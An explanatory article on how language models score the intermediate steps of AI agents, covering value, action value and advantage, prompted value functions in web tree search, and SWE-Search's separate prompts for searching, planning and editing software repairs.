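# How language models score the intermediate steps of AI agents

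## What it means to give an intermediate step a value

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or changing a file, and reading the results. People often use agents to repair software. Say a user reports that a calendar program shows some appointments a day early. The agent searches the code for the function that formats dates, opens two files, writes a plan, edits a line and runs the tests. Only the tests show whether the work was any good. The search produces a list of file names and the planning produces a paragraph of text, and no program can mark either one right or wrong.

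Researchers want to score intermediate steps with a number so that a program can compare several possible next actions and follow the most promising, pick the best of several finished attempts, or train the agent to act better. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides the uses into extra computation while the model is working and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The number often comes from another language model that reads what the agent did. Despite the amount of work on producing these numbers, researchers have not fully settled what they should measure.

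A step is one action of the agent, with the reasoning written before it. A trajectory is the sequence of steps and results from the start of the task to its end. The state is all the information the agent has at one point: the bug report, the history so far and the latest result. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting as a decision process under partial observation, because the agent sees search results and error messages but never the full condition of the environment. The paper also distinguishes actions that acquire information from actions that change the environment. In the calendar case, the search is the first kind and the edit is the second. Much of the difficulty in scoring steps comes from this difference.

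### One reward at the end

The simplest signal is an outcome reward R, which depends only on the end result. R = 1 if the tests pass, and R = 0 if they fail. A process reward is a score for a single step, and a process reward model produces such scores.

Outcome reward is hard to dispute, but it comes only once per attempt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods distribute credit, reports that agent trajectories run from 10 to over 100 turns. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail result therefore gives at most one bit of information about some 64 decisions. Many training methods give every step in an attempt the same credit, so in a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues,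 2026) points out that training then discourages useful actions in failed attempts and reinforces unhelpful ones in successful attempts.

In principle, one could tell the useful steps from the useless ones by repeating the task enough times. But longer tasks need more attempts, because the effect of each action mixes with the effects of all the actions before and after it. Working out how much each step contributed is called credit assignment, and reinforcement learning had standard tools for it long before language models.

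### Value, action value and advantage

Suppose the agent has just read the calendar bug report and has two options. It can guess where the fault is and edit at once, in which case it will pass the tests with probability 0.4. Or it can search the code first. Half the time, the agent finds the faulty function and then succeeds with probability 0.9. The other half of the time, it finds that date handling is scattered over a dozen files and then succeeds with probability 0.3.

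Three quantities describe this choice. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set them out in general form for simulated walking robots, with rewards at every moment that add up to a total. When the only reward comes at the end, they reduce to this:

V(s) = E[R | s]

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is a state, a is an action, and E is the average over everything that may follow, given how the agent will continue. V is the value of the state. Q is the action value, the final reward expected after taking a particular action, before the result of that action is known. A is the advantage, which is Q minus V.

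Editing at once has an action value of 0.4. Searching has an action value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Searching passes no tests and fixes no code, so its immediate reward is zero, but it is still the better action. The value of the starting state depends on how often the agent chooses each action there. If it chooses each half of the time, the value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Searching then has an advantage of +0.1, and editing at once has an advantage of −0.1.

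Subtracting V from Q matters when a program compares steps taken in different states, because Q reflects both how good the step is and how good the state was before it. Within one state, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking, and Q alone already places the search above the edit. Across states, the ranking can change. If a lucky search brings the agent to a state with a value of 0.9, a careless next step that lowers the value to 0.85 still has a higher action value than the search did. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, gives a similar example in which a search procedure that keeps only the steps with the highest action values retains one that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raised it by 0.20.

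For a real bug, nobody knows the numbers given above as 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, so a value estimator has to estimate them. A value estimator is a language model that estimates value or action value.

### Correct, closer to the end, or more likely to succeed

Some step scores are not meant to estimate any of these quantities. The scores that Zheng and colleagues survey predict whether a step is correct, how plausible it is or how much progress it makes, and these can differ greatly for the same step.

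Process reward models were first developed for mathematics, where a step is a line of working that usually either follows from the earlier lines or does not, so the standard score is the probability that the step is correct. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) writes this as r(sᵢ, q) = p(sᵢ is correct | q), where q is the question and sᵢ is the i-th step, and scores a partial solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. The formula does not account for what comes next, so 64 steps that are each 95 percent likely to be correct score about 0.04, whether or not the solution is about to succeed.

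Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish process reward models, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether a correct answer will follow. The two can disagree because a model can reach a right answer after a wrong step, or a wrong answer after a right step. They trained scoring models on three kinds of labels and tested how well each found the first error in a solution. Human labels of correctness gave an average F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 56.5 from 264,000 samples. Labels from a language model acting as judge gave 46.5 from 860,000 samples. Labels that estimated value, based on how often sampled continuations reached the right answer, gave 40.1 from the same 860,000. When the task was to choose the best of eight complete answers, the order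 reversed, but the gap was small, with 65.9 percent accuracy for the value labels and 64.9 percent for the human ones. A plain majority vote over the eight answers did better than either, at 66.2 percent. Noise in the value labels probably explains part of the much larger gap in finding errors, but training a model to predict future success also does little to teach it to spot errors that don't affect the final answer.

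Correctness is hard to apply to an agent's steps. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentPRM* that an agent on the web can click the wrong button, press "back" and return to where it was. It is hard to say whether that click was incorrect, since it used up a step but did little other harm. The search in the calendar case has the opposite problem. Its query may be well formed, but that doesn't distinguish it from queries that have nothing to do with dates.

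Another option is to score a step by how much of the task is done. Zheng and colleagues mention ProgRM, a model that bases its rewards on task completion. This is sensible for a task that breaks into known parts, and the scores are easy to explain. But it ranks the calendar agent's immediate edit above its search, which is the wrong order, because the edit produces a patch that looks like most of a repair, while the search produces nothing that will be in the finished work. Xi and colleagues describe a similar case on the web, in which an agent must leave a page and log in before it can post a comment. Logging in counts as a step backwards if progress is measured by distance from the target page. A model that scores visible progress will give useful searches low scores, which is roughly what happened in SWE-Search, a 2024 system for repairing software.

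Value, action value and advantage instead measure the chance of success. By this standard, the search and the log-in both earn credit, and so may a clumsy or even mistaken step that puts the agent on the way to an answer. Setlur and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both call the advantage "progress", by which they mean a change in the chance of success, not a larger share of the work completed. Readers of a paper that uses a "progress reward" therefore have to check which of the two it measures.

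The chance of success also has drawbacks as a standard. Nobody can determine it just by looking at the step, and it leaves out qualities that have no effect on the outcome, such as tidy code when the tests don't check for tidiness. A correctness score is better for an auditor who wants to know whether the agent reasoned soundly, but the chance of success is more relevant to choosing what the agent should do next.

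### Scoring before or after the result

Once the agent's search has returned, a scoring model that reads the result can score the search by subtracting the value of the old state from the value of the new one. If the search found the faulty function, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. If it found a dozen scattered files, the score is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The agent made the same right decision on the same information in both cases, but it gets a negative score in the second.

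The two scores average to +0.1, the advantage. Schulman and colleagues show more generally that the change in value from one state to the next, plus any reward received in between, on average equals the advantage of the action, provided the values are accurate. If the values are inaccurate, the average is wrong too, and more data will not correct it.

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) treats the randomness of the environment as moves that a second player, nature, makes between the agent's moves. It proves that the final return is the starting value plus the advantages of the agent's actions (skill) plus the effects of nature's moves (luck). In the calendar example, the search contributes +0.1 of skill, and its result contributes +0.3 or −0.3 of luck. An unlucky result leaves the agent at 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3. If the agent still passes the tests, the remaining +0.7 comes from the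 skill and luck of later steps.

Scoring the search after the tests have run makes the score noisier still. The search then gets 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 if the attempt succeeds and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if it fails. The agent succeeds 60 percent of the time after a search, so the average is still +0.1. But the standard deviation is now 0.49, compared with 0.3 when the search is scored just after its result comes back and zero when it is scored before.

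Wang and colleagues give an example from a training run in a simulated web shop. Two attempts at the same purchase reached the same product page and clicked the same, correct flavour of meat snack. One attempt bought the item in 8 steps, while the other went back to browse more pages and took 23. An existing method, which compares attempts that pass through the same state and discounts late rewards, scored the click +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one, on a scale of standard deviations. Their own method shrinks such scores where later events account for most of the variation, and it gave +1.07 and +0.35. This reduces misplaced credit but does not always remove it. In a household task where the agent had to cool a pot, washing the pot did not cool it but scored +4.13 in the only attempt that later succeeded. The correction lowered that score to +0.86.

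Scores given after a step's result is known are useful for deciding which line of work to continue. If the agent's current position has a value of 0.3, a program making that decision should take this into account, however well the agent chose. Using the same score to judge the choice is a problem, because a good choice can still lead to a low score.

In mathematics the issue hardly arises, because the next state is just the old text with one more line. There is no result to wait for, so the scores before and after it are the same. Xi and colleagues make the same assumption for agents when they compute the advantage as the difference between consecutive action values. One could defend that for the calendar program too, since a search of unchanged code returns the same lines every time and the uncertainty is in what the agent knows. The unlucky search revealed that the bug was hard but did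 not make it any harder. The 0.6 is an average over all the bugs that would look the same to the agent at that point. Someone who restored this code and reran the attempt after the search would find 0.9 or 0.3, never 0.6. Rollouts, which are continuations of a task run to see how it turns out, therefore tend to measure the step with its result included.

### What the agent would otherwise have done

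Searching has an advantage of +0.1 only for an agent that searches half of the time. If the agent searches with probability p, the value of the starting state is 0.4 + 0.2p, and the advantage of searching is 0.2 × (1 − p).

| How often the agent searches first | Value of the starting state | Advantage of searching | Advantage of editing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Half of the time | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
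| Always | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |

If an agent always searches, the search has an advantage of zero. Its action value is still 0.6, as in every row, but it is no better than the agent's usual behavior. An agent's advantages in a state always average to zero over its own choices. This is convenient for training, because an existing habit needs no further reinforcement. It can mislead anyone who reads the scores as a report on the agent's work, since a zero may mean that the step was useless or that the agent would have taken it anyway.

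A step's value also depends on how the agent continues after it. In the calendar bug example, the search is worth nothing if the agent would succeed from every state or fail from every state, because the search doesn't change its chance of success. Setlur and colleagues make this argument about what they call the prover, the model whose chances of success define the score. They find that a prover somewhat different from the model in training works best, and that it can even be the weaker of the two. In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang concludes more generally that a different comparison action or a different way of continuing defines a different quantity, and warns against combining these quantities into one unspecified number called "credit".

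### The worth of looking first

The idea that looking around can be worth a definite amount, even before anyone knows what it will show, comes from decision theory and is older than any of these methods. Ronald Howard of Stanford University founded information value theory in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*, an article on decision analysis. The article describes the value of information as the expected gain from the better decisions it allows. In its example, a person without an umbrella has a 10 percent chance of heavy rain ruining a $500 suit, which is an expected loss of $50. An umbrella costs $20, so buying one is the sensible choice. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy one only on rainy days, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18.

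The calendar search works the same way. The agent gets 0.6 if it searches first, compared with 0.4 for editing immediately, its best option without searching. The value of the information is the difference, 0.2, which is also the advantage of the search when the agent would otherwise always edit.

All of that 0.2 comes from the agent acting differently after the search. If the agent reads the result and then makes the edit it had already planned, its overall chance of success is still 0.4. The result may still be informative, since the edit may now look 60 percent likely to work, or only 20 percent, but those chances must average to 0.4 because the edit hasn't changed. Information that changes no decision has no value in Howard's sense, however much it changes the agent's expectations. Later work on agents measures a related quantity called information gain.

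A search also uses time and some of the agent's limited number of steps. If that lowered the chance of success by more than this figure of 0.2, the agent would do better to guess.

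## How a prompted language model scores a step

The easiest way to estimate the value of a state is to prompt a general-purpose language model. A program sends the model the task and a record of what the agent has done, with instructions on what to judge and which scale to use, and extracts a number from the reply. This needs no training data, and a researcher can change what the score measures by rewriting a few sentences of the instructions, though they can just as easily do so by accident.

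### Ratings for partial solutions

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used ratings of this kind to search for solutions to puzzles. In one puzzle, Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and then rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collected three ratings per candidate and kept the five best candidates at every step. It solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard games, while GPT-4 solved 4 percent when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass. For a writing task, where a plan is hard to rate on its own, the model compared several plans and voted for one.

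*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents. The system uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and uses estimated values to choose which branch to extend. The model reasons about a state and then scores it. The system combines this score with a second one based on self-consistency, the idea that an answer that recurs across samples is more likely to be right. The model gives its score only after the environment has responded to the action, so the score covers both the action and its result. With GPT-3.5, the average score on a simulated web shop rose by 22.1 points to 75.9, but the system also had the model reflect on its failures, so the gain can't be attributed to the step scores alone. Zhou and colleagues describe the model's score as a measure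 of progress, but they instruct the model to rate the correctness of the trajectory, which is a different quantity.

### What the model sees and what it answers

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, describe a prompted value function for web agents in enough detail to follow it step by step. They tested it on WebArena and VisualWebArena, two benchmarks in which an agent carries out tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. They write the value function as

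v_t = f_v(I, {o₁, …, o_t}) ∈ [0, 1]

Here, I is the user's instruction, and o₁ to o_t are the agent's observations up to time t. The function f_v is a call to GPT-4o, which can read images. In practice, the model receives the instruction, the most recent screenshots, the list of past actions, the address of the current page and the agent's latest response.

This list omits the agent's own reasoning, and there is a case for doing so. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), a study of how judges compare web agents, cites experiments in which researchers distorted a judge's verdicts by changing the agent's stated reasoning but not its actions or observations. It also mentions WebJudge, a later method that improves evaluation by first identifying the task's requirements and the relevant screenshots.

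Koh and colleagues' prompt defines success separately for finding information, reaching a page and changing a page's content. The model writes out its reasoning, then outputs "success" or "failure" and, on another line, whether the agent is on the right track. A success counts as 1, a failure on the right track as 0.5, and any other failure, or a reply that the program cannot read, as 0.

Because a language model writes from left to right, the reasoning comes before the verdict so that the verdict can draw on it. *Self-Taught Lookahead*, the method in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025), uses the same order. It is less clear that the reasoning makes a single score more accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' verdicts on sequences of tool calls with those of a fixed program. Switching one judge's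 reasoning on or off changed its agreement with the program by at most 0.3 percentage points in 24 comparisons. The sequences were complete, though, and reasoning may matter more when a task is half done.

Koh and colleagues' system also uses the reasoning to get varied verdicts on the same state. It samples 20 replies at a setting that lets the reasoning differ from one reply to the next, then averages the verdicts to get the score. If one verdict is "success", 12 are "on the right track" and seven are neither, the state scores (1 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 + 7 × 0) / 20 = 0.35.

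Other prompts use different scales, and some combine several judgments into one number. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model rates the agent's chance of success from 0 to 1 but is also told to consider how close the agent is to the goal and whether it has made errors, so the score mixes chance of success with progress and correctness. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores single web actions from −3 to +3. A clearly useful action gets +3 if the judge is certain and +2 if it is somewhat uncertain, so the size of the score reflects the judge's confidence more than how much the action helped. *MASTER* (2025) has the model give its confidence separately from the score, and its search gives less weight to low-confidence scores.

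### How the scores steer the search

Koh and colleagues use the scores in a best-first search, which always explores the most promising known state next. The program keeps a queue of states ordered by score. It takes the first state in the queue and has GPT-4o score it. The agent then generates 20 suggestions for the next action, and the program keeps the five most common. It carries out each of these in the browser and adds the resulting states to the queue.

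The new states enter the queue with the score of the state they came from, and each gets its own score only when the program takes it from the queue. Scoring all five at once would require more backtracking, which the program does by resetting the website and repeating every action up to that point. Suppose the starting page scores 0.4, so its five successors enter at 0.4. If the first one scores 0.2, the states after it enter at 0.2, and the program tries one of the other four next. If that one scores 0.6, the states after it move to the front. So if the agent runs a useful search on the website and the resulting page gets a low score, the program explores the states after that page later, or possibly never.

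The search looks at most five actions ahead (the depth, d = 5), considers five actions from each state (the branching factor, b = 5) and scores at most 20 states (the budget, c = 20). It stops early if a state scores above a set threshold. The agent then goes to the best state found and starts a new search there. It can take at most five actions in the whole task.

### The results from 2024

On the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 18.9 to 26.4 percent, the best published result at the time. On the 812 tasks of WebArena, the rate rose from 15.0 to 19.2 percent. An agent built on the weaker Llama-3-70B improved from 7.6 to 16.7 percent on VisualWebArena, with GPT-4o still doing the scoring.

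These figures are now dated. Koh and colleagues' own comparison includes several WebArena agents that did much better without this search, including AgentOccam, which reworked the agent's inputs and reached 43.1 percent. The more lasting result comes from a test on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, in which the researchers kept the agent the same and changed the value function.

| Source of the scores | Tasks solved |
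|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, no averaging | 28.5% |
| LLaVA (a smaller open model), average of 20 replies | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 replies | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 replies | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's true reward | 43.5% |

The true reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 for everything else, so it gives no credit for partial progress. It still added 19 points to the success rate because it identified successful attempts for the search. GPT-4o's scores added 4 points without averaging and 12.5 points when averaged over 20 replies. One percentage point is two tasks here, so the smaller differences could be chance, but averaging increased the number of successful tasks by 17.

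Koh and colleagues also used the same value function to pick the best of several finished attempts, without scoring intermediate states. The success rate levelled off at about 30 percent after seven attempts. A search with a budget of five, which needs about as much computation as five attempts, reached 32 percent. Scoring intermediate states was therefore slightly better for the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew with a larger budget. However, search was slower, because a budget of 20 can require up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search.

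### Ties and unstable rankings

Averaging helps so much partly because the scale has only three points. For example, the model might say that the agent is on the right track in 60 percent of its replies for state A and 40 percent for state B, and never say "success" for either. A would score 0.30 and B 0.20 with unlimited replies, but the averages of only a few replies often don't show which state is better.

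| Replies per state | A scores higher | Tie | B scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 20 | 87% | 6% | 7% |

With one reply each, the two states tie almost half the time. Five replies each break most of those ties in favour of the better state, but the worse state still scores higher about as often as before. Even 20 replies each give the wrong order or a tie in 13 percent of cases, and a search compares far more than two states.

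A finer scale makes exact ties less common, but it doesn't make the scores more consistent. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 score finished passages from 1 to 10, five scores for the same passage had an average standard deviation of about 0.56. The average of five such scores has a standard error of about 0.25, so if two passages' averages differ by a quarter of a point, their order could easily be wrong.

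Later systems try to rely less on small differences between separate scores. *Agent Alpha* (2026), a search method for agents that operate a computer, argues that language models do not use a numerical scale consistently from one call to the next, so it has the model score all the candidate actions from a state together. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) notes that models tend to give mediocre steps high scores, and it has the model judge how much a step improved on the state before it. The search continues along the same line if the value has risen and tries something different if it has not. Both methods make neighbouring steps easier to compare, but they do not help if the model misunderstands what makes a step good.

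### Asking whether the task is done

Under Koh and colleagues' prompt, an agent asked for information succeeds only by stopping and giving the answer. The scoring model must count any other action, such as a click or a typed query, as a failure. This rule is sensible for judging finished attempts, and Koh and colleagues adapted their prompt from one used for that purpose. In the middle of an attempt, however, the rule prevents any search from scoring more than 0.5.

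Suppose a user asks what a shop charges for returning a parcel. In one branch, the agent has opened the returns policy and has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly. In another, it has guessed a fee from a banner on the home page and stopped, and the scoring model marks the guess correct in 60 percent of its replies. The first branch scores at most 0.5 because it is unfinished, while the second scores at least 0.6. If the budget runs out now, the program chooses the guess. With a few more steps, the agent would read the policy, give the answer and probably score higher than the guess. The limit on unfinished branches therefore does the most harm on tasks where finding the information takes many steps. Koh and colleagues report success rates by website and by difficulty but not by type of task, so their results don't show how much the limit lowered the success rate.

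The answer "on the right track" also covers steps that leave the agent with very different chances of success. In the calendar example, the search left the agent with a 0.9 or a 0.3 chance, depending on the result. A scoring model could reasonably answer "on the right track" every time in both cases, giving both a score of 0.5. An edit would also score 0.5 if the model judged it a success in half of its replies and a hopeless failure in the other half. The researchers chose 0.5 as the number for an unfinished task that is going well, so the score is not a probability and has no fixed relation to how often such tasks succeed.

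Asking whether the task is nearly done does not solve the problem, because a useful search also scores low on visible progress. Koh and colleagues warn that their value function is designed for web navigation and will probably work less well for software agents. There, it might need other evidence, such as records of the code running. SWE-Search, which used a prompted value function for software repair, ended up giving it different instructions for different kinds of work.

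### How stable the scores are

Random variation between replies is fairly easy to measure, but most of the evidence concerns whole tasks or pieces of text. *WebDS* (2025), a benchmark of data-science tasks on the web, ran its judge five times on 800 tasks. The judge gave the same score, on a scale of 1 to 5, in all five runs for 91.3 percent of them. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less agreement on a benchmark of chatbot answers, where the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. Agreement on a half-finished search is probably closer to that for chatbot answers, because there is no final result to check.

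The effect of wording varies too. *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, shortened and reordered the criteria in its judge's prompt. The overall scores of four systems fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points and their ranking did not change, although an average over 30 tasks can hide larger changes in single scores. Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with one that had separate criteria for each aspect of the work. For one pairing of judge and agent, the structured prompt improved agreement with the reference program by 4.8 to 6.5 points. For another, it improved agreement by 3.9 points on easy tasks but slightly reduced it on hard ones. Their judges used the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 as Koh and colleagues, and at least 94 percent of the disagreements between judges were about whether a score should be 0.5, which is usually the score in question for an unfinished task.

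The closest evidence on single steps comes from *Agent Step Value* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which replayed the 11 steps an agent had taken on each of 100 biomedical questions. It scored each step by how much the step changed the scoring model's preference for the known correct answer, calculated from the model's output probabilities rather than from a written rating. When the scoring was repeated with nothing changed, a step switched between helpful and harmful in only 0.3 percent of comparisons. When the scoring model was also given a summary of the state, which the same model had written in a separate call, the results with and without the summary disagreed in 48.3 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

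A follow-up experiment on the retrieval steps suggests one reason. Before the agent had retrieved anything, 97 of 100 summaries already contained a claim of support for at least one of the possible answers. This can make the model confident too early, so finding real evidence seems to add little or even do harm. Zhang and Li then added an instruction to use only explicit evidence in the summaries. Among the 65 steps that found evidence, the average score rose from −1.9 to +3.9, on a logarithmic scale where +0.7 doubles the odds of the correct answer. They did not check the summaries in the main experiment for unsupported claims, so early confidence may not explain the 48.3 percent.

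Their experiment changed what the model saw, so it gives little evidence about the effect of changing only the wording of the instructions. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reordered the parts of a prompt for judging single agent actions, but that judge checked for hallucinated actions rather than estimating value. No published test appears to reword a value prompt like Koh and colleagues' and report how the scores of individual steps change.

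Some researchers deal with sensitivity to the prompt by averaging scores across different versions of it. *MCP-Bench* (2025), for example, scores each task five times with the criteria in a different order. This reduces the variance, but Zhang and Li point out that if a step looks helpful under one set-up and harmful under another, whether the average is positive or negative can depend on how much weight each set-up gets. Repeating the same prompt does not expose such a problem. If the instructions define every unfinished search as a failure, 20 out of 20 replies may agree on a score that is too low. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures repeatability separately from agreement with people.

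## Separate evaluation prompts for searching, planning and editing

In *SWE-Search*, Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024) repair software using Monte Carlo tree search and prompt a language model to score the steps. They report that the model at first gave low scores to useful steps, including searches that had found the right file. They then wrote separate prompts for searching, planning and editing, and say the model became much better at recognising what each step was for.

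### The agent and its tree

The SWE-Search agent builds on Moatless Tools, an open-source project started by Albert Örwall. Moatless Tools treats a repair as a sequence of states, such as Search, Plan and Edit, and the type of state determines which actions the agent can take. In the original version, a plan could lead only to an edit. SWE-Search lets the agent move from a plan to any other type of state, so it can search again partway through a repair if its first reading of the code was wrong. But because nothing forces it towards an edit, it can also loop between states without making one. With GPT-4o and no tree search, the adapted agent repaired 25.7 percent of the bugs in the benchmark, compared with 24.3 percent for the original.

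The agent sees only a small part of the code at a time. Moatless Tools divides files into spans, such as a function, a class or a block of imports, and the agent can see more by searching or by requesting particular files and spans. It can also run the project's existing tests and write new ones. It does not know which tests the benchmark uses to judge repairs, so the tests it runs may all pass on a repair that fails the benchmark's tests.

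A tree search has to return to earlier states to try other actions. SWE-Search saves each code change as a commit in git, a version-control program, and restores the right commit when it goes back. It runs the tests in a separate container, which it resets and updates with the current patch before each run. This is practical because the agent changes little besides the code. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* points out that the intermediate states of many environments, including Docker containers, are hard to save and restore, which often rules out tree search. It instead uses a trained action-value estimator to look one step ahead and to choose between complete attempts.

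### A score with an explanation

A value agent, which is also a prompted language model, evaluates each state in the tree. Antoniades and colleagues write its output as

(v_t, ε_t) = V(s_t, a_t, {s₀, …, s_{t−1}}, {a₀, …, a_{t−1}})

Here, s_t and a_t are the current state and action, and the sets in braces contain all the earlier ones. The value agent therefore reads the whole trajectory, including the code in view and the results of any tests, along with instructions on how to assess the current state. It returns a score v_t from −100 to 100 and a written explanation ε_t.

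When the program returns to the parent state to try another action, it gives the agent the explanation. In one example, an agent using the open model Qwen2.5-72B was repairing SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It edited the code, ran some tests, which passed, and declared the work finished. The value agent could not determine that the repair was wrong, but it identified cases that the tests might have missed and gave a low score. The program returned to the parent state and showed the agent this criticism. The agent then wrote new tests, which failed, and made further edits that fixed the bug.

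According to the paper, this loop often explains why SWE-Search repaired bugs that the plain agent could not. The feedback also made the agent's attempts more varied. Without it, the agent often did almost the same thing each time it returned to a state, and searching a tree is of little use when its branches are nearly identical, however well the program scores them.

The same arrangement can make a wrong score more harmful. If the value agent rates a good search as useless, the program is less likely to continue from it. If the program later returns to the parent state, the agent also reads an explanation saying that its search was a mistake, and may avoid searching when it should search more. The paper has no example of this, but the risk follows from using the explanation as advice.

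### A successful search with a low score

Antoniades and colleagues give two example outputs from the value agent. In both, the agent's action was effective in finding the right file. The value agent failed to recognise this under the general prompt and gave a low reward, but it gave a high reward under the prompt for searches. The paper reports that, before the switch to separate prompts, the value agent consistently gave low rewards when the agent had correctly decided that it needed more context, even though the agent went on to find the files.

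One likely reason is that a model with general instructions for judging a repair looks for repaired code, and there is none after a search. The model may also take a search as a sign that the agent does not know what to do. A prompt written for searches explains what makes a search good, so the model does not have to work out how the search contributes to the repair. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2025) conclude in their talk slides, *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search*, that language models can evaluate a vast variety of states if they receive reasonable guidance for each type.

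The two outputs do not show that the new prompt is more accurate, because a prompt that raised the score of every search would have the same effect. Suppose the calendar agent could run a useful search for the function that formats dates or a useless one for the code that sets the colour theme. Under a general prompt, these searches might score −20 and −30. If a new prompt gives them 80 and 70, both scores rise by 100, but the model is no better at telling the searches apart. If it gives them 80 and −40, the model has improved at telling them apart. A test of the prompt therefore has to include bad searches as well as good ones.

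### What earns a high score

The paper's appendix contains four prompts, because it has separate prompts for searches and requests for more context. The slides summarise the prompts for searching, planning and editing, each of which uses the full scale from −100 to 100.

| Prompt | What the model judges | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether the request is relevant, necessary and specific, and whether it helps to solve the problem efficiently | Accuracy and need |
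| Request for more context | Whether the requested code is likely to help | Likely usefulness |
| Plan | Correctness, mistakes and test results, and whether the agent is making progress or repeating itself | Completeness and efficiency |
| Edit | Correctness, optimisation and test coverage, with penalties for missing tests and unnecessary changes | Quality of the solution |

A search deserves 100 if it was necessary and specific. In the calendar program, a query for the function that formats dates would score well, while a query for the word "calendar" would score badly because it would match half the code. Of all these criteria, necessity is the closest to the value of information in decision theory, because a search for code that the agent has already read will rarely change what it does next. Specificity is less reliable, because a broad query may be the best one available when the agent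 knows almost nothing about a codebase.

A request for more context usually names the code to retrieve, so there is little to judge in its wording. The model instead judges whether that code is likely to help. This is fairly close to estimating the action value, because it concerns what the action will contribute later.

The plan prompt is largely about finished code and test results, so it matches its name less well than the other prompts do. The agent's design probably explains this. Each time the agent enters a Plan state, the program runs the test files that the agent has in view and gives it the results. Planning is therefore often a review of work already done, and completeness is a reasonable standard for it. But a repair may also begin with a plan, before the agent has changed any code. If the calendar agent writes an excellent plan after its first search, a model that follows the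 plan prompt closely could undervalue the plan because nothing is complete and no test result has improved. A model using the general prompt undervalued the search for the same reason.

The edit prompt is for judging an agent's claim that it has finished. A score of 100 therefore means a correct solution with good tests and no unnecessary changes. This standard suits a one-line repair better than a bug that needs changes in three files. After the first of the three edits, the tests still fail and most of the solution is missing, even if that edit is correct.

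Antoniades and colleagues define the value of a state as its ability to reach a final solution that resolves the issue, which is close to the usual meaning of value in reinforcement learning. The prompts replace this with the criteria in the table, which are qualities that ought to go along with it, such as relevance for a search and test coverage for an edit. A model can judge these more easily from a half-finished attempt, but each relates differently to the chance of success.

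### Comparing 60 with 60

The different meanings of the scores matter mainly because the program often compares searches with edits. The agent can go from a plan to any type of state, so a search and an edit can compete as branches of the same plan. If both score 60, the program treats them as equally good, although the search's score means that the query is fairly well aimed and the edit's score means that the solution is fairly good.

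Suppose the calendar agent already has the faulty function in view. If it edits now, it has an 80 percent chance of passing the tests. If it searches again, the chance is 75 percent, because the search adds no information and uses up a step. But the value agent might give the edit 50 because it comes without a new test, and the search 65 because the query is precise and looks useful. The program would then continue from the search. If this keeps happening, a prompt that corrects for undervalued searches makes the agent search too much.

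The program could also use the value agent's scores to choose between finished attempts, by taking the one with the highest average step score. The number of steps of each type would then affect the choice too. An attempt with four searches at 80 and a final edit at 40 averages 72. An attempt with one search at 80 and a final edit at 60 averages 70. The program would choose the first attempt, even though its final edit scored 20 points lower, because its additional searches raise its average.

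*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on a trained reward model for software agents, argues that such models should be tested on more than whether they can pick the best of several attempts. Their scores should also separate good attempts from bad ones in general and be well calibrated. If the scores represent chances of success, calibration means that attempts scored 0.6 succeed about 60 percent of the time. The paper is mainly concerned with training, where poor calibration makes the reward unreliable, but calibration would also put scores for searches and edits on the same scale.

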